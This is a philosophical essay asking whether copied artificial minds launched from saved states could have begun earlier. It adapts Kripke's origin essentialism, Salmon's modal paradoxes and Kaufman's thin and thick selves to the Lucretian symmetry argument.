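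Mikeda's framework also recommends stronger protection for systems when there is good evidence that they have an autobiographical memory and a continuing sense of self. B would have A's memories of its first hundred days at launch, so an assessor could count B as a separate subject without treating it as if it had started with no memories.

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, questions whether identical instances should be counted separately. Suppose several isolated computers run the same emulated human life, with the same inputs and random numbers. Kent asks whether this is worth several times as much as running the life once, or only about as much, because there is only one life, lived in an unusual way. This doubt would apply to B and C if they ran identically after launch. Once their experiences differ, there are two lives to value, even if they share a beginning.

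### What is left for Lucretius

Lucretius' argument requires a time before the fork existed. On the new-individual view, that time lasts until day 130, although B and D seem to remember much of it. The operator also determined when they began by choosing the launch date, so the essential-origin reply is hardest to defend on this view. Parfit's best description gives the same dates, but he holds that identity is not what matters, and the relation that does matter connects both forks to A's life from day 0. For him, therefore, the time before A started is much more like the blank ages before birth than the days the forks remember are.

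On the multiple-occupancy view, D existed throughout the 130 days before its launch. Neither D nor A existed before day 0, so D could have begun earlier only if A could have. The same holds for B, except that B may not have existed during its thirty days in storage. Those days fall between two parts of B's life, so they are not the prenatal nonexistence that Lucretius described.

Stage theory gives the same dates when the question is about psychological continuity. On both theories, launching B on day 101 would have shortened a pause and copying D on day 101 would have changed the date of a separation, but neither change would have made a fork begin earlier.

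## Could the same fork have been launched earlier?

Suppose B began at its launch on day 130, as the new-individual view holds. If the operator could not have created B by launching the file sooner, it must be because any fork launched earlier would have been someone else. Whether it would have been someone else depends on what makes B the fork it is.

According to Kripke's origin principle, a table could not have been made from different wood, and a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm. A fork has neither kind of origin, but five features of its start might play the same role: the copied state, the source, the hardware, the act of copying and the date. The philosophers discussed below wrote about tables, ships and human beings, so this section adapts their arguments to forks.

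### What could count as a fork's origin?

If only one of these features is essential to a fork, and everything else about its start could have been different, the consequences for B and D are as follows.

| Essential feature | Earliest start for B | Earliest start for D | Does it distinguish B from C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied state | day 100 | day 130 | no |
| Source | day 0 | day 0 | no |
| Hardware | when the machine became available | when the machine became available | yes, if they started on different machines |
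| Act of copying | disputed | disputed | yes |
| Date | day 130 | day 130 | no |

The copied state is the most natural choice, because it determines what a fork remembers and how it is inclined to act when it starts. On this choice, B could have begun at any time from day 100, but D could not have begun until A reached the state that the operator copied on day 130.

A "state" can be either a pattern or a particular record of that pattern. If the operator kept a backup of the day-100 file on another disk, there were two records of one pattern. A strict follower of Kripke might say that B had to come from the very file the operator used, and that launching the backup would have produced a different fork with the same memories. But Belshaw suggests that Kripke's examples persuade people when a change of material would make a noticeable difference later, as with a table made of ice, and seem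 much less convincing when it would make almost none. Using a perfect backup would make no difference later, which is a reason to doubt that it would have produced a different fork.

If only the pattern matters, B didn't have to be copied from A. Belshaw imagines that all human embryos are alike until their surroundings shape them, and concludes that he could then have had different parents. Likewise, if another mind had happened to reach exactly the state that A reached on day 100, a copy of that mind could have been B. Anyone who finds this hard to accept can also require that B come from A. That requirement doesn't rule out an earlier launch, because A had been running since day 0.

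The pattern could also have appeared sooner. Suppose A lived in a closed simulation, and the operator had run A and the simulation at twice the speed. A would then have reached its day-130 state on day 65, and D could have begun that day. So the copied state prevents D from starting earlier only if we hold A's history fixed.

Hardware is the closest thing a fork has to the matter in Kripke's principle. If the operator bought B's machine on day 120, and B had to start on that machine, then B could not have begun on day 110. But the purchase date is an accident, and it is hard to see why it should limit when B could have existed. The machine is also not enough to identify B, because it can run one fork in the morning and another in the afternoon.

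Copying A to create B took two steps. The operator wrote A's state to a file on day 100 and loaded that file into a running process on day 130. Writing the file did not prevent an earlier launch. Loading it was B's launch, so saying that B had to come from that act leaves open whether the same act could have happened earlier. People do talk of bringing a wedding forward, as if the same event could have had another date.

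Ballarin examines a view, drawn from one of Kripke's footnotes, that a thing is essentially the product of the process that made it. This would make everything about B's launch essential to B. Arthur Prior had argued along similar lines in 1960 that there is no time at which a thing could have had a different origin, because nothing is possible for it before it exists, and once it exists its origin is settled. If he was right, an early launch was never possible for B, since B did not exist on day 100 and its origin was already settled by day 130.

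Ballarin reports the usual objection to Prior's argument, which is that it proves too much. It also implies that Caesar's parents could not have conceived him anywhere else, and even that Caesar could not have failed to exist. By the same reasoning, B could not have started on the next machine. A defender who wants to fix the date but not the machine needs an idea of what B is that doesn't come from the history of the launch. Kripke was more permissive. He thought he might have been deformed if something had damaged the egg he grew from, although he presumably did not exist at the time. By that standard, we can consider a history that departs from the actual one on day 100 and ask whether B is in it.

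Treating the start date as essential to a fork would rule out an earlier start, but it just asserts what the essential-origin reply is supposed to explain. The date also doesn't distinguish B from C, which started on the same day.

### Two lives from one beginning

An early launch seems to satisfy Nagel's principle that one person's possible lives can diverge from a common beginning. B's actual life and a life that starts from the same file on day 100 both begin with the same memories, and they diverge once the forks have different experiences. If the file is the common beginning, the principle allows both to be ways B's life could have gone.

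But B's and C's lives also diverge from that file, and B and C are two forks, so a shared starting state can't be enough to make two lives the lives of one individual. Nagel claimed only that one person's possible lives *can* branch in this way, which allows lives that start alike to belong to different people. On this reading, his principle is true of forks, but we can't use it to determine whether the fork from day 100 would have been B. If the principle instead meant that lives with a common beginning always belong to the same subject, B and C would be one individual with two lives.

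A defender of Nagel could count the launch as part of the beginning, along with the file. B and C would then have different beginnings, as they should. But the principle doesn't settle whether B's launch could have happened earlier, on day 100, or whether a launch that day would have been a different one.

### Launching one file twice

Stored files offer the essential-origin reply an argument that is not available for Nozick's spores. A spore hatches once. If it hatches early, nothing remains to hatch later, so no possible history contains both the early hatchling and the person who would have hatched on time. An operator, however, can launch a saved file repeatedly. Suppose that the operator had launched a fork on day 100, which we can call E, and had still launched B on day 130. The argument then goes:

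1. The operator could have launched both E on day 100 and B on day 130 from the same file.
2. E and B would then have been two different forks.
3. Things that are distinct in one possible history are distinct in every possible history.
4. So E would not have been B even if the operator had launched E and never used the file again.

It seems to follow that B could not have begun on day 100, because the fork that began then would have been E. This argument is the strongest defence of the essential-origin reply for forks. It relies on the ease of copying, which at first seemed to weaken the reply.

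The argument resembles one that Kripke sketched for tables in *Naming and Necessity*. Suppose a carpenter made a table, T, from one block of wood. The carpenter could also have made another table, U, from a second block. T and U would then have been different tables. So even if the carpenter had made only U, it would not have been T. Kripke called this "something like proof" that T could not have come from the second block.

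Kripke added the condition that making one table must not affect whether the other could be made. Belshaw points out that human reproduction doesn't always meet this condition. Many people are sure that they could not have had the same mother and a different father, but Kripke's argument doesn't support them, because a single egg can't contribute to two separate embryos, one with each father's sperm, in the same history. Spores fail the condition for a similar reason, but a saved file meets it easily.

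### The missing premise

Salmon (1979), in *How Not to Derive Essentialism from the Theory of Reference*, argues that Kripke's proof is incomplete. Kripke shows that one particular table, U, could never have been T. He needs to show that *no* table from the second block could have been T. In symbols, where □ means "necessarily":

What Kripke shows: □(U comes from the second block → U ≠ T)

What he needs: □(for every x, x is a table from the second block → x ≠ T)

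To get from one to the other, Kripke has to assume that any table the carpenter could have made from the second block would have been U. As Salmon observes, this treats a table's origin as sufficient for being that table in order to prove that it is also necessary. Salmon finds Kripke's conclusion quite plausible, but objects that the extra premise is already a substantial claim about essences, although Kripke had hoped to rely on little more than the necessity of identity and distinctness. Salmon reports in a footnote that Kripke told him he had independently realised he might have made this sort of error.

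The repeated-launch argument has the same gap. It shows that E could not have been B, but this doesn't rule out that B could have begun on day 100. Someone who thinks B could have begun then can accept all four steps and say that the early fork is E in some possible histories and B in others. To exclude this, a defender has to add that any fork the operator could have launched from the file on day 100 would have been E.

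A writer can easily assume this premise without noticing, by using the name "E" both for the fork that runs alongside B and for the fork that starts alone. Salmon makes a similar complaint about Hugh Chandler's example of a ship whose planks are removed one by one and later reassembled. Chandler used one name for the reassembled ship in two imagined situations without first establishing that it was the same ship in both. Calling the lone early fork "B" would be equally premature.

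The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Origin Essentialism* follows a series of attempts to state the missing premise for tables. In the simplest version, the same matter always makes the same table. But wood that became a pedestal table could have become a folding table instead, which seems to be a different table. Requiring the carpenter to follow the same plan solves this problem, but someone could still collect the wood removed from a table over years of repairs and build a second table to the original plan, as with the ship of Theseus. A further version therefore applies only when a table is the only one ever made from that wood to that plan.

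That last version is false when adapted to forks. It becomes the premise that if a fork could have been the only one launched from the file, then any lone fork from the file would have been that fork. The operator could have launched B on day 130 and omitted C, so the premise implies that any lone fork from the file would have been B, even one launched on day 100. B could then have begun thirty days earlier. But the operator could also have launched only C, so the premise implies that the same lone fork would have been C. That would make B and C identical, which they are not.

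For tables, Salmon can answer a similar problem by saying that the second table to come from the wood could not have existed without the first. This doesn't help with B and C, since the operator could have launched either without the other. Graeme Forbes holds the stronger view that a thing's place in the order is essential to it. Suppose B started just before C. On Forbes's principle, B had to be the first fork from the file and C the second. If the operator had launched a fork on day 100, that fork would have been the first, and so B. The repeated-launch argument would fail at its first step, because any later fork would have been C or one after it.

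So a principle that philosophers introduced to defend the importance of origins would allow B to begin earlier. But the principle is not very believable for forks, because it implies that if the operator had run a brief test from the file on day 110 and then launched two forks as planned on day 130, B would have been the test. The encyclopedia also notes that the claim that order matters has less intuitive support than the origin principle it is meant to protect.

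A defender of the repeated-launch argument does better to include the moment of launch in the missing premise: if a fork starts alone from this file, on this machine, at this moment on day 100, then it is E. This doesn't openly assume that B's launch date is essential, and it has some appeal. If two possible histories match in every detail, including everything the fork later thinks and does, it is hard to see how the fork in one could be a different individual from the fork in the other. Salmon calls the corresponding premise about tables with the same matter and plan, and even the same structure molecule for molecule, "exceedingly plausible, almost to the point of being indubitable".

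### One second earlier

With this premise, the argument rules out much more than a launch on day 100. If B started at noon on day 130, the operator could also have launched a separate fork from the same file one second earlier, so B could not have started even then. Nor could B have started on a neighbouring machine, since the operator could have launched another fork there at the same time. Nagel allowed that a person could have been born slightly earlier, through premature birth, but on this argument a fork could not have started at any other time, and even a network delay before the launch would have produced a different fork.

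Salmon describes a puzzle for the natural view that B could have begun slightly earlier, but not thirty days earlier. Suppose a ship of 100 planks could have started with up to two different planks, but not three. A ship built to the same plan with 97 of those planks and three others would be a different ship. The second ship could also have started with slightly different planks. We can choose 100 planks close enough to both original sets that either ship could have been built from them. Two different possible ships would then have the same planks and the same plan. Ren's *Two Modal Paradoxes and Their Solutions* (1994) calls this the Four Worlds Paradox because it compares each ship in two possible situations.

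The same thing happens with launch times. Suppose B could have begun up to two seconds before noon, and no sooner. A fork launched three seconds before noon would be someone else, F. If forks have a margin of two seconds, F could have begun one second later. So B and F could each have been the fork that started from the file two seconds before noon. The file, the machine and the moment don't determine which of them it would have been, although the missing premise requires them to.

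A defender therefore seems limited to denying that B could have begun even a moment earlier, which is hard to believe, or allowing a margin and losing the premise that completes the argument. Salmon notes one possible escape, which is to say that the two situations are each possible from a different starting point but not possible relative to each other, so the premise never requires comparing them. This reply depends on an unusual view of possibility, which Salmon holds and which also bears on D.

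### Which fork would an early one be?

Suppose the operator had run the whole launch procedure on day 100 instead of day 130, starting one fork on each of the machines that B and C actually used. It would be natural to say that B and C had both started thirty days earlier. The repeated-launch argument is an objection to this, because the operator could have run the procedure on both days and produced four forks. But as before, that shows only that if both launches had happened, the early pair would not have been B and C. If the operator had instead moved the launch to day 100, there would have been no later pair to distinguish them from.

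We could seemingly use the machines to identify which early fork would have been B and which C, but they would be a poor guide if the procedure had assigned them at random. The problem is clearer if the operator had launched only one fork on day 100 and never used the file again. Would that fork have been B, C or neither?

Belshaw discusses Bernard Williams's example of two men with equally good claims to be Guy Fawkes. Like a closest-continuer theorist, Belshaw thinks the tie defeats both claims, but that the other's claim may succeed if one man is removed. Kripke's tables are different, because T is plainly the original and removing it doesn't turn U into T. The case where E runs alongside B is like the tables, because E would still be E without B. With the lone early fork, there is nothing to rank. B and C came from the same file on the same day, so whatever makes the lone fork a good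 candidate for being B makes it an equally good candidate for being C.

One answer is that identity is primitive. On this view, which fork exists is a further fact that doesn't depend on files, machines or anything else. The lone fork could then have been B, C, or someone who never actually existed, and these three possibilities would be alike in every other respect. Salmon accepts this kind of difference between his ships. He thinks one would be this ship and the other that ship, and that nothing more explains the difference, though he admits this may sound unpalatable.

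On this answer, B could have begun earlier, but nobody, including the fork itself, could ever find out whether a lone early fork was B. Kripke and Alvin Plantinga would not regard this as an objection in itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* explains, they argue that we can understand the claim that Bertrand Russell might have been a playwright without a test for recognising him in other possible situations. We just suppose that Russell himself had written plays. We can suppose in the same way that the operator had launched B on day 100. But supposing something doesn't make it possible, and while few people doubt that Russell could have written plays, the possibility of an earlier B is what is in dispute.

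Lewis's counterpart theory, the model for Sider's stage theory, gives a less mysterious answer. B could have begun earlier if a counterpart of B begins earlier in another possible world. The lone early fork starts from the same file as B and C, so it can be a counterpart of both. In that case, B could have begun on day 100, and so could C. When E runs alongside a fork launched on day 130, the later fork resembles B more closely, so E need not be B's counterpart there. A counterpart theorist can therefore accept that E and B would have been two forks, and still hold that an early fork in another history represents what could have happened to B.

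If the lone fork is a counterpart of both B and C, however, then B and C could have been one individual, although they are actually two. Ramachandran (2020), in *Chisholm's Modal Paradox(es) and Counterpart Theory*, thinks we should be prepared to accept contingent identities and regards counterpart theory as the obvious way to accommodate them. A defender of the repeated-launch argument can't accept them, since the argument relies on the assumption that distinct things could never have been identical.

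Ramachandran also reports a technical fault in Lewis's original 1968 system. Suppose Z is an unrelated mind with no counterpart in any world where B has an early counterpart. Then "B could have begun early" can be true while "B or Z could have begun early" is false, because the second sentence requires a world with counterparts of both. Later versions of the theory would have to fix this, since adding "or Z" to a true claim about what is possible should not make it false.

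It may instead be indeterminate whether the lone fork would have been B. Belshaw thinks that facts about identity depend on what reasonably informed people would say on reflection, and that sometimes no answer strikes them as right. If he is correct, operators might eventually settle the matter by how they talk. If they routinely spoke of bringing a fork's launch forward, it could be true that the same fork had started sooner. Without any such practice, both sides would be in difficulty, because the essential-origin reply requires the early fork to be definitely someone else, while those who hope that B began too late need it to be definitely B.

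### Copying D a little sooner

The copied state is a stronger reason to think D could not have started earlier, because A kept changing until the operator copied it. If exactly that state is essential to D, D could not have begun even one second sooner, unless A had been paused for that second. This seems too strict. A might have only noticed a sound in the last second before the copy, and a fork without that memory would hardly have been someone else. Kripke also left room for small differences, since he denied only that the table could have come from a "completely different" block of wood.

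But small differences add up. Suppose the operator could have created D one second earlier than they did. If they had, they could have created it one second earlier still, and so on. After 86,400 steps, D begins a full day earlier. After 11,232,000 steps, it begins on day 0, when A had just started and had none of the experiences D remembers. If D's identity depends at all on the copied state, a fork from that moment could not have been D.

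This is a version of a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm raised in 1967. Let Sₖ mean that the operator copies D *k* seconds before the actual time, and let ◇ mean "possibly". The reasoning starts like this:

◇S₁

□(S₁ → ◇S₂)

□□(S₂ → ◇S₃)

Each further line takes D back another second. The first two lines imply ◇◇S₂, that it is possibly possible for D to begin two seconds earlier. To conclude that it is simply possible, we need the rule that whatever is possibly possible is possible. This is the characteristic axiom of the system S4, and most philosophers accept it for this kind of possibility.

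Salmon, following Chandler, rejects the axiom. Suppose D could have begun at most an hour earlier than it did. If the operator had copied D half an hour sooner, a start an hour and a half before the actual time would have been within the limit, though it is actually outside it. So that start is possibly possible without being possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any sharp limit leads to this result, and that a vague one raises much the same problem. In *Impossible Worlds* (1984), Salmon writes that no precise principle setting such a limit is "knowably true".

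Lewis objected that Salmon had no right to ignore the worlds in which D begins much earlier. "Accessible or not, they're still worlds," he wrote. Salmon answered that a possible world is an abstract description of how everything might be, and that some such descriptions are of impossible situations. So a description in which D begins on day 0 doesn't show that D could have begun then.

Ramachandran accepts this answer but raises another objection. Some people who think that an object could not have had a wholly different origin mean that this is impossible without qualification, as it is impossible for a human being to be an elephant. Salmon's solution conflicts with their view because it still implies that such an origin is possibly possible, with "possibly" repeated enough times. In D's case, about eleven million repetitions would be needed to reach a beginning on day 0.

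Timothy Williamson raised a different problem, which Ramachandran illustrates with a shipbuilder whose computer is about to choose planks at random when the power fails. For forks, suppose that a timer was due to copy A at a randomly selected second of a given day, but the power failed before the second was selected. No fork resulted, but there were 86,400 possible starts. If a difference of one second never makes for a different fork, then the fork that would have started at each second is the same as the one that would have started at the next. Identity is transitive, so the first possible fork is the same as the last. This is a contradiction if a difference of a whole day does make for a different fork, and the argument doesn't use the S4 axiom.

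Salmon responds to Williamson that some neighbouring pairs may not be determinately identical, because some possible ships are closer to actuality than others. Ramachandran finds this unconvincing, since the alternatives in the example are equally possible by stipulation. If a timer gives every second the same chance, it is hard to say why one possible fork should be closer to actuality than the next.

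Counterpart theory uses resemblance to deal with both puzzles. In a long series of photographs of one face, each may look like the next, although the first looks nothing like the last. In the same way, a fork copied one second earlier can be D's counterpart, and a fork copied a second before that can be the first fork's counterpart, but a fork far enough along the series need not be D's counterpart. Lewis therefore doesn't have to treat any world as inaccessible. But Ramachandran points out that Lewis's original theory still makes a wholly different origin possibly possible, if "possibly" is repeated enough times. Forbes keeps the S4 axiom and treats the puzzle as an ordinary case of vagueness, like the question of how many grains make a heap. In the version of counterpart theory he prefers, statements can be true to a degree, so the claim that D could have begun at a given time could become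 gradually less true as that time gets earlier. Ramachandran favours a combination of Forbes's approach and his own.

On any of these accounts, how far back D could have begun should depend on how much A had changed, which elapsed time measures only roughly. If A had sat idle for the eight hours before the copy, D could have started from exactly the same state eight hours earlier. But if A had changed its mind about everything it cared for during the last minute, starting D even one minute earlier might have been too early.

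## Does Kaufman's argument from biography cover forks?

Frederik Kaufman's version of the essential-origin reply works fairly well for D but not for B. He argues that we care about a self with a particular biography, which could not have begun earlier, so he doesn't need to decide whether a fork launched on day 100 would strictly have been B. But B had a hundred days of biography before it was launched, and the operator could have launched a fork with the same biography thirty days sooner.

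Kaufman and his critics wrote about human beings. The conclusions about B, C and D extend their arguments to cases they were not discussing.

### The self that death threatens

Kaufman has defended this argument in a series of papers since the 1990s. He answers the frozen embryo case by saying that an earlier start would have produced the same organism but not the same person. This answer depends on an ambiguity in the term "human being". *Is Death Bad?*, his short summary from 2020, explains that the term can mean either a human organism or a person, in the sense of a centre of rational self-awareness. A patient in a permanent coma is a human organism but not a person in this sense. Superman, if he existed, would be a person but not a member of our species.

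In a 1999 paper he called these the thin self and the thick self. The thin self is whatever makes someone the individual they are, and Kaufman leaves open whether that is a body, a brain, a soul or an origin. The thick self is the person with a particular set of memories, beliefs, values, projects and loved ones, and he thinks this is what people fear losing when they fear death. He imagines that his own thin self had grown up among Inuit. He would wish the resulting man well, but would care no more about his death than about any other stranger's.

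Kaufman (2011), in *Late Birth, Early Death, and the Problem of Lucretian Symmetry*, uses this to distinguish early death from late birth. Even if he dies tomorrow, he can now easily imagine his biography continuing past then. He can't imagine it starting earlier, and asks how he could have met his wife before she was born. To exist earlier, he would have to lose everything except his bare essence, which would then acquire other memories and attachments. He thinks that losing so much would itself be a form of death. Since nobody can be deprived of the impossible, an early death can deprive the thick self of time, but a late birth can't. Kaufman presents this as an objective difference between the time before birth and the time after death, which would justify different attitudes to them.

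Kaufman's example of his wife proves less than it seems to. If he had been born ten years earlier, he might still have met her on the same day, as a man ten years older. But he would have grown up among other people and events, and might have become a man who had little in common with the actual Kaufman. So the argument depends mainly on how upbringing shapes a person, and less on the order in which people are born.

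Belshaw supports a similar conclusion by imagining that one night he loses nearly all his memories and acquires a wholly different character, and that from then on the person in his body insists on being called Bill. Belshaw thinks he would have ceased to exist that night. He reasons that if such a change in the middle of a life can end a person, then radically different development from the start would mean that the person never existed.

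That reasoning moves from what someone could survive to how someone might have developed. Critics have accused Kaufman of confusing these two questions. Kaufman (2013) replies that birth and death really do differ in what is possible, because to imagine a later death "we just imagine a continuation of my established biography".

### Do people care only about the thick self?

John Martin Fischer and Daniel Speak replied to Kaufman in 2000 that people can sensibly compare lives in which they would have become very different people. Someone might decide that they would have been better off growing up in the Inuit community. Fischer describes this as a preference about which thick self one's thin self is associated with. Cyr mentions two ordinary examples, wishing for wealthier parents and wishing for a childhood in a more civilised century. If these wishes are reasonable, Kaufman has to explain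 why wishing for an earlier birth is different.

Kaufman answered that preferring something doesn't show that it was possible. That is true, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Fischer and Speak think the man raised among Inuit would have been Kaufman in a sense that matters to Kaufman, and their examples are evidence about what matters to people.

Pettigrove (2002), in *Death, asymmetry and the psychological self*, objects that the psychological self may explain why Kaufman, Nagel and Belshaw feel differently about birth and death, but not why most people do. Kaufman can reply that he is trying to justify the difference in attitude, not explain why people feel it. Pettigrove also asks us to imagine learning in middle age that somebody had nearly kidnapped and sold us as babies. We would think that we had almost had a very different life, not that we had almost failed to exist. This example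 is harder for Kaufman because it suggests that people identify with the baby, who had hardly any biography.

It is also unclear which self prefers one life to another. Kaufman and Fischer agree that a thin self has no point of view, so it can't compare lives. If the thick self makes the comparison, it seems to be wishing itself out of existence. Fischer suggests that the subject of harm is something more complex, such as a thin self together with a capacity to step back from any particular thick self and evaluate it. Johansson notes in *Past and Future Non-Existence* that he criticised this suggestion in a 2008 paper, where he also considered several interpretations of Kaufman. On one interpretation, only basic personality traits and attitudes are essential to the thick self, while on another the thick self is a bare first-person perspective. He thought the second would not help Kaufman,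 because a perspective that doesn't depend on any particular memories could presumably have existed earlier.

Johansson later argued that the distinction is unstable. If the thin self is a soul or a living body, it can presumably think, remember and make plans, so it would have all the features that were supposed to belong to the thick self.

Stokes proposed in 2024 that Kaufman and Fischer had drawn the line between the thin and the thick self in the wrong place. For him, the thin self is a person's present awareness, experienced from the inside, and the thick self is the person other people can identify, with a body and a history. He follows Nagel's remark that, from the inside, being this particular person can seem an accident. For example, a reader of the Icelandic sagas in modern Japan can ask whether it would have been better to be a medieval Icelander. In Stokes's view, the reader's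 present self is comparing two persons. That self need not suppose that it existed in medieval Iceland, because he thinks it is a mistake to ask when a self of this kind began or how long it lasts.

Stokes concludes that Kaufman's reply to Lucretius fails, though he doubts that Lucretius was right. He also anticipates the objection that he has shifted from whether an earlier birth was possible to how people form preferences about one. This objection is serious for the deprivation account, because preferring to be associated with a different person doesn't establish that the same subject could have had another life.

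### B's past was ready by day 100

Even if Kaufman is right about all of this, his argument fails for B. A human acquires a biography only after their life begins, so moving the beginning changes the biography. B's biography was already in the file on day 100, so launching B then would not have required a different upbringing or the earlier birth of anyone B remembers.

Kaufman argued that we could die later because we only have to imagine an established biography continuing. An early launch of B meets the same condition, because the biography was established by day 100 and a launch that day would have continued it.

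An earlier launch would even have been better for B's thick self, which on Kaufman's account includes loved ones and current projects. Suppose that on day 100 A was helping an engineer design a bridge. B starts on day 130 intending to finish the design, but A finished it on day 120, and the engineer has since had many conversations with A that B doesn't remember. If the operator had launched B on day 100, B's plans would still have matched the state of the work. An earlier beginning would have deprived Kaufman of the projects and relationships that make him who he is, whereas B lost touch with some of its own because it started late.

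It is also hard to separate B's thick self from its thin one. Johansson complained that some candidates for the thin self already have memories and projects. The copied state, the most natural candidate for B's essential origin, contains all the memories and projects B has at launch. So Kaufman can't concede that B's thin self could have started on day 100 while denying that its thick self could have. If B's essence were instead its hardware, and the operator bought the machine on day 120, then the thick self could have started on day 100 but the thin self could not have started before day 120, which is the opposite of Kaufman's result.

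A related reply has the same problem. Meier (2018), in *What matters in the mirror of time*, applies Parfit's distinction between identity and what matters to different possible lives. He argues that the time we missed before birth and the time we will miss after death are alike in identity but differ in psychological continuity, which is the basis of self-interested concern. For B, they don't differ in continuity, because a fork launched on day 100 would have started with exactly the same psychological links to A's past as B did. Meier's reply rests on continuity, so no one can defend it by pointing out that the early fork might not have been identical to B.

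D is a better case for Kaufman, because a copy made on day 100 would have lacked thirty days that D remembers. How much this matters depends on what happened in those days. Johansson notes that Kaufman grants that not every detail of his psychology is essential to his thick self. If A did only routine work in those thirty days, D's thick self could probably have started without them. But suppose that on day 110 A took up the project that D cares about most. A copy made on day 109 would have lacked that project, while one made on day 111 would have lacked only some routine days.

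### After the launch

So far we have compared forks at the moment they start. B then ran for ten days and formed memories that no other instance has. A fork launched on day 100 would have spent its early days differently. These differences might seem to give Kaufman a better argument about B on day 140 than on day 130.

At launch, none of B's biography came from its own running. By the time the operator deleted it, ten of the 110 days in its biography did, or about 9 per cent. If B had run for a hundred days, the share would have been half. C is still running, so it will reach half on day 230 and nine-tenths on day 1030. For a human being, the share is 100 per cent from the start.

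On day 1030 C could say that it has met nearly everyone it cares about since its launch, and that a fork launched on day 100 might have met other people instead. Kaufman's 1999 wording gives this some support, since he says he is reflecting on the fortunes of the self he currently is. But if the answer depends on the current self, it changes over time. The late launch would have deprived C of thirty days if C considered it on day 130, but of nothing if C considered it on day 1030, even though the launch and the alternative to it were the same. The deprivation account compares whole lives, and the result shouldn't depend on when somebody makes the comparison.

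Kaufman's treatment of death also makes it hard for him to rely on the growing share. If the operator had not deleted B on day 140 and B had run for another 900 days, the 110 days that B actually had would have made up only about 11 per cent of its 1,010-day biography. Kaufman needs to count the extra 900 days as B's loss, because otherwise death could never deprive anyone of a long future. So he can't say that a life belongs to a different self just because the actual self never had most of its experiences. A life that continued from B's saved state on day 100 should then count as one of B's possible lives too.

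A defender can rightly point out that living longer would have added to B's biography without taking anything away, while an earlier launch would have replaced the ten days that B actually had after launch. Elizabeth Harman uses a similar difference in her answer to Lucretius. She thinks people have good reason to be attached to the relationships and plans in their actual lives, and to find a life without them undesirable even if it would have been better for them.

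Rabenberg (2021), in *Lucretian Puzzles*, thinks this answer works at most for some people. He distinguishes not wanting to exchange something you have for something better from not wishing you had acquired the better thing in the first place. Someone who has owned a car for five years might reasonably refuse to swap it for a better one. It is less clear that she has any reason not to wish she had bought a better car five years ago, since she would then never have become attached to this one. Rabenberg allows that attachments to children may be different, but he notes that Harman's answer doesn't apply to anyone whose important attachments would all have survived an earlier start.

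B is in that position at launch, because everything it cares about comes from A's first hundred days. By day 140 B might have one or two attachments that an earlier launch would have prevented, and by day 1030 C might have many. These give C a growing reason not to *wish* for an earlier launch, but Kaufman's argument requires an earlier launch to be impossible for C, and the attachments don't make it impossible. Similarly, a woman who moved to another town at twenty may be unable to wish at fifty that she had stayed, because she would never have met her husband, but she could still have stayed.

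### Whose biography is it?

A defender could say instead that B's biography began on day 0, when A's did. B remembers that day as its own, and on Kaufman's view B should care about the life it remembers. A could not have begun much earlier with the same biography, because it would have met other people and worked on other things. The same would then be true of B, so Kaufman's reply to Lucretius would apply to B as much as to A.

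This answers Lucretius about the time before day 0, but it makes the thirty days in storage an interruption, as the multiple-occupancy view does. Nothing in B's biography prevented its life from continuing on day 101, so if the interruption deprived B of good days, Kaufman's argument doesn't show that the loss was unavoidable.

Another defence uses the twin problem. C has the same first hundred days as B, so an early launch might only have produced somebody with that biography, who need not have been B. This defence is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that a thick self consists of a biography, because B and C would then have had a single thick self at launch. If the operator had deleted B one second later, that thick self would have continued in C, and B's deletion would not have destroyed what Kaufman thinks people fear losing. Deleting B on day 140 would have been more like a ten-day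 amnesia than a death. Yet B had a future of its own to lose, whether or not C survived.

To avoid this result, the defender has to add something that distinguishes B's thick self from C's from the start, which could be B's own point of view. Kaufman says he cares about his conscious awareness of his life from the inside, and B is aware of its own experiences and not of C's. But Kaufman thinks the details of his life make up this awareness, and B and C have the same details at launch. If the point of view is separate from those details, Johansson's objection applies, because there is no obvious reason it could not have started sooner. Stokes would reject the question of when it could have started, which would not help Kaufman either.

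The defender could count the launch as part of what makes B's thick self distinct. That would distinguish B from C, but the argument would again depend on whether the same launch could have happened earlier. Kaufman appealed to biography to avoid relying on questions about origins.

### Moving everything back in step

Kaufman allows one exception. A thick self could have begun earlier if we could "push everything back in time in lock-step unison". For a human being, this would mean moving parents, friends and most of history, and Kaufman considers such possibilities too remote for missing them to be a misfortune. For an artificial mind, "everything" might be much smaller, because only what reaches the mind can shape its biography. If A lived in a closed simulation, the operator could have moved everything back by starting A and the simulation a month sooner. Rabenberg says it takes some effort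 to imagine "sliding back" one's whole life and adding more at the end, but an operator could actually do this with A.

Running A and the simulation at twice the speed would also bring D's launch forward, to day 65. A's state that day would be exactly the one D started from only if A received the same inputs in the same order and at the same points in its processing. Any random numbers would also have to be the same, and any clock A consulted would have to show simulated time. If A noticed that the date was wrong, it would form memories that D doesn't have.

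This doesn't work if A's inputs depend on dated events in the outside world. Suppose that on day 90 A read the result of an election held that day, and that everything else A learned came from the simulation. At double speed, A would be ready for the result on day 45. The operator could pause A until day 90 but could not supply the result sooner. The remaining forty days of A's life would then take twenty, so D could have started on day 110 instead of day 65. If A had read fresh news every day until day 130, running it faster would not have let D start any earlier.

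Conversations cause a similar delay. If A had spent its days talking with the engineer, she would have needed the same time to think and reply, however fast A ran, and A could not have discussed the election result with her before anyone knew it. Kaufman raises the same problem when he asks about meeting his wife before she was born, though here the gap is a matter of weeks.

The operator might have guessed the election result and, on day 45, shown A a forged report that turned out to match the real one word for word. A's state on day 65 could then have been exactly the state D started from. A fork made from it would have had the same thick self as D if a thick self consists only of memories and dispositions. But Kaufman also describes a thick self as having a particular history and particular loved ones. If the operator had forged the engineer's messages too, the fork would remember a friendship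 that had never existed, which seems to be a different biography. An early launch of B avoids this difficulty, because by day 100 A had really lived through everything that B remembers.

Replay also tests whether time since launch matters. Suppose the operator logged every input and random number in A's first hundred days. On day 130 the operator starts a fork, R, from A's initial state and feeds it the log at ten times the original speed. By day 140 R has reached A's day-100 state. All of R's biography comes after its launch, as a human being's does. But the operator could have started the same replay on day 100, when the log was complete, or even on day 90, since R would not have caught up with A until day 100. R would then have had the same biography 30 or 40 days sooner.

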